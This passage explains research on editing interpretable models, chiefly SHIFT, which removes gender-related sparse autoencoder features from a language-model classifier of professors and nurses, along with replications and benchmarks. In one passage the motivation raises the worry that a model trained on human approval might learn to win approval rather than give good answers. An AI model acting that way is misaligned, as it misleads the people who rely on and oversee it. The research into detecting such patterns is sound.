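Some of the users' choices may also have removed useful features. The researchers judged only 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes to be clearly about the squares, a third of the number users removed on average. Replacing the lost features would require retraining the network or adding new prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues' software can add randomly chosen patches from the training photographs as prototypes, but Enouen and Galhotra did not include it in their comparison.

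In a second test, Donnelly and colleagues edited a skin-lesion classifier, aiming to remove ten of its 21 prototypes because they highlighted areas outside the lesion or duplicated other prototypes. Removing nine raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that removing the tenth would make the classifier fit the training data much worse. When they removed it anyway, test accuracy fell to 57.9%.

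They present this as protection against an unreasonable edit. But the training and test images came from the same collection, so the fall in accuracy shows that the model depended on the prototype without showing that the prototype was medically relevant. The more strongly an unwanted pattern predicts the label in the training data, the more likely the software is to advise against removing it.

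## Occupation from biographies: removing gender from a language-model classifier

The concept models for photographs had readable concepts built in, but most language models do not. Language models turn a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new lists from earlier ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made part of a language model readable after training, then removed what they did not want it to use. They call the method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

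The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn occupation, gender or a mixture. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A recruiting tool that relied on gender could overlook male nurses and female professors, but the researchers built this classifier only as an experiment.

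Reweighting cannot help here, because the training data contain no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to. Marks and colleagues chose this extreme case partly because they worry about advanced language models trained on human approval. If the answers that people approve of during training are always the good ones, nobody can tell from the data whether a model has learned to give good answers or to win approval.

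The researchers used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They averaged its activations over all the words in each biography and trained a logistic regression on the averages, without changing the language model. In the paper's final version, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, which has over two billion parameters.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up activations

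Researchers call the individual numbers in an activation neurons, and a single neuron rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites the activation as a sum:

activation = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + ... + constant + remainder

Each v is a fixed list of numbers that represents one pattern, and each f gives the strength of that pattern at a particular word. Researchers call these patterns features, although nobody chooses them in advance as people do for a GAM. The remainder is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

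reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the f's)

on a large collection of ordinary text. The second part pushes most of the f's to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. People can often name such features.

In an invented example with two neurons, a "female pronoun" feature has the pattern (1, 0) and a "nursing" feature has (0.6, 0.8). A word has the activation (2.2, 1.7), which the autoencoder splits into

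1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) + remainder (0, 0.1)

Switching off the pronoun feature changes the activation to (1.2, 1.7) and leaves the nursing feature intact. Setting the first neuron to zero instead would remove the information about the pronoun, but also some of the information about nursing.

### Finding and judging the features

For Pythia, the researchers used 16 autoencoders with 32,768 features each, more than 500,000 in total. To find the ones that mattered, they estimated

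effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − loss with the feature as it is

The loss is the cross-entropy for predicting occupation. Measuring every effect exactly would mean running the model again for each feature, so they estimated the effects from slopes. If the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit a feature falls, switching off a feature with a strength of 3 should raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope can change as the feature falls, so they averaged it over ten points.

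This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers looked at the texts in which each feature was strongest and at the words it made the language model more or less likely to predict. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In all, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to occupation.

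Machine-learning researchers found the most influential features in the Pythia classifier fairly easy to interpret, rating them 81.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave its most influential neurons an average of 36.0. Randomly chosen features scored only 52.8, so the high rating for influential features does not show that most of the 500,000 features are clear.

Marks and colleagues edited the classifier by setting the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model read a biography. As an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same biased biographies, with those features still set to zero.

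### What removal and retraining achieved

The table compares both versions with a classifier trained on balanced data.

| Classifier | Pythia, occupation | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, occupation | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Removal alone | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
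| Removal, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The ideal is 50%, because half the people in each occupation are women.

The two accuracies also show how the classifier does on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and on people who break it:

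accuracy on people who fit = occupation accuracy + gender accuracy − 50%

accuracy on people who break it = occupation accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

The original Pythia classifier correctly classified 99% of the people who fit the pattern but only about 25% of those who did not. A test set drawn from the training data would have shown only the 99% accuracy.

For Pythia, removal alone produced most of the improvement, more than tripling worst-group accuracy without any new data. Retraining afterwards raised average accuracy to match that of the classifier trained on balanced data. The project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes the two classifiers as performing the same, though the edited one's worst-group accuracy was still about three points lower.

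For Gemma, removal alone eliminated nearly all the dependence on gender, but the classifier was then right for only 50% of its worst group. The figures imply that it was right for about 99% of the other group that breaks the pattern. Removal had probably shifted its predictions towards one occupation for everybody, as it may have shifted the bird concept model's predictions towards one class. Correcting the intercept might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Retraining the intercept and the weights together raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%.

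The choice of features mattered, because switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to pick the features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these from the Pythia classifier gave the same average accuracy as removing the ones they chose themselves, but a lower worst-group accuracy (62.9%). On Gemma, this selection did somewhat better than their own, with a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%.

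A concept bottleneck model was a stronger baseline. It was trained on the same biased data but scored each biography only on its similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and needed no autoencoder. On Gemma it reached 90.2% accuracy on occupation and 86.7% in its worst group, far better than removal alone, but on Pythia it did worse than removal. It required developers to know which words were relevant to the task, whereas SHIFT requires them to recognise what is irrelevant.

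### Why retraining did not bring gender back

In the bird photographs, plain retraining after removal replaced the removed background concepts with new ones. Using gender would likewise improve accuracy on the biased biographies, yet the retrained classifiers hardly used it. This is probably because SHIFT switches features off inside the language model, so later layers work from activations that contain less information about gender. That weakens both the direct effect of gendered words and the proxies the model computes from them. In the bird classifier, setting a concept's weight to zero changes only the final formula, and the network still computes every other concept from the whole photograph.

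Removing pronoun features does not weaken gender proxies that come from other words. For example, if women's biographies mentioned children more often, a classifier could still use that difference. The low gender accuracy after retraining suggests that such clues were weak here or that the removed features also captured them.

### Deleting the gendered words instead

A more basic doubt comes from *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later replication posted on the AI Alignment Forum. It divides the 55 Pythia features into 10 that act on individual words before the first layer and 45 that act later. It also tests the much simpler correction of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a classifier on the remaining text.

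| Correction | Occupation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Removing only the 10 word-level features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Removing only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words and training on the first layer | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Deleting the words worked about as well as removal followed by retraining. Word deletion is also a form of retraining on cleaner data, and it needs neither autoencoders nor biographies of male nurses. But the result depends on the layer. With activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%.

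The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, but it doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Single words can reveal both occupation and gender, so success here is weak evidence that SHIFT would work on patterns spread over whole sentences, such as flattery. One commenter accepts the criticism and worries that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion does.

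The same commenter points out that SHIFT can expose a pattern nobody has noticed, while deleting words requires knowing what to delete. This would be an advantage, but the biographies experiment doesn't test it, because Marks and colleagues put the gender pattern into the data themselves and knew what to look for when they judged the features. A better test would give the features to people who did not know what was wrong, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with their image models.

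### Which pattern the classifier learns

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, with a language model instead of a person judging the features. They also found that a single newer autoencoder raised Pythia's accuracy to 90%, compared with the 88% they obtained with the original 16.

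Their Gemma classifier had learned a different signal from the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. After training on male professors and female nurses, its predictions matched occupation for 86% of the balanced biographies and gender for only 64%. To get an effect large enough to measure, the researchers had to remove occupation and test whether the classifier became better at predicting gender. They report that the language model, the learning rate and the batch size all affect which signal a classifier learns.

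A developer with only the biased data could not tell these classifiers apart by accuracy, because both signals give the right answer on that data. Reading the features could reveal the difference. This is a better argument for SHIFT than its final accuracy, which a list of gendered words can match.

### Benchmarks and larger models

The biographies have since become a standard benchmark, which *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, also uses. The benchmark score is the share of the possible improvement that removal achieves:

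score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with the right labels − original accuracy)

By this measure, removal alone in the original experiment scores 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure and seven others to more than 200 autoencoders. Most autoencoder designs did worse at removing unwanted patterns as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, even when the researchers switched off more features.

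They suspect that large autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features. An editor might then remove a feature for "she" in medical texts and miss another for "she" in academic ones. In a related fault called absorption, a feature that seems to cover a whole category fails in arbitrary cases because other features represent them instead. Removing the feature leaves those cases untouched, and the problem isn't visible in the chart of its typical examples. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B, but their advantage in removing unwanted patterns did not appear on a smaller model. Simpler methods also beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

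Better features may matter less if retraining follows. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the original autoencoders with ones specialised for rare concepts. This raised worst-group accuracy after removal alone from 76.0% to 88.5%, but after retraining the two versions were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. Switching off selected features reduced its stereotypes without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. Choosing features by their influence on the model's answers worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education. A selection method that worked on the biographies may therefore not work elsewhere.

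Two papers from 2026 question the use of autoencoder features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* argues that extremely large activations interfere with autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the assumption that neurons are a poor starting point. Marks and colleagues had given up on judging neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. A small set of neurons would be easier to search, but a person would still need to be able to interpret each one.

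### What a GAM editor can see that a SHIFT editor cannot

A person editing a GAM can read every term, but the person using SHIFT read only 67 of more than 500,000 features, selected by a computer's estimate of their importance. Many weak features below the selection threshold could together carry a lot of information about gender.

People also guess each feature's meaning from examples. A GAM's asthma term applies to patients with asthma by definition, but a feature they name "female pronouns" may respond to something else in texts they did not see. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

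The effects of an edit are also harder to trace than in a GAM, because switching off an early feature in a language model can change thousands of later ones. These changes may have helped suppress proxies for gender, but they can also damage information about occupation, and nobody can calculate the damage by inspecting the removed feature.

Finally, the edit does not remove what the autoencoders failed to explain, which in Pythia was between 1% and 17% of the variation in the activations, depending on the part of the network. The classifier can still use any information about gender in this unexplained variation, and a person has no feature to inspect for it. Tests on the balanced biographies showed that the retrained classifiers made little use of it, but a developer who had only biographies of male professors and female nurses could not have run those tests.
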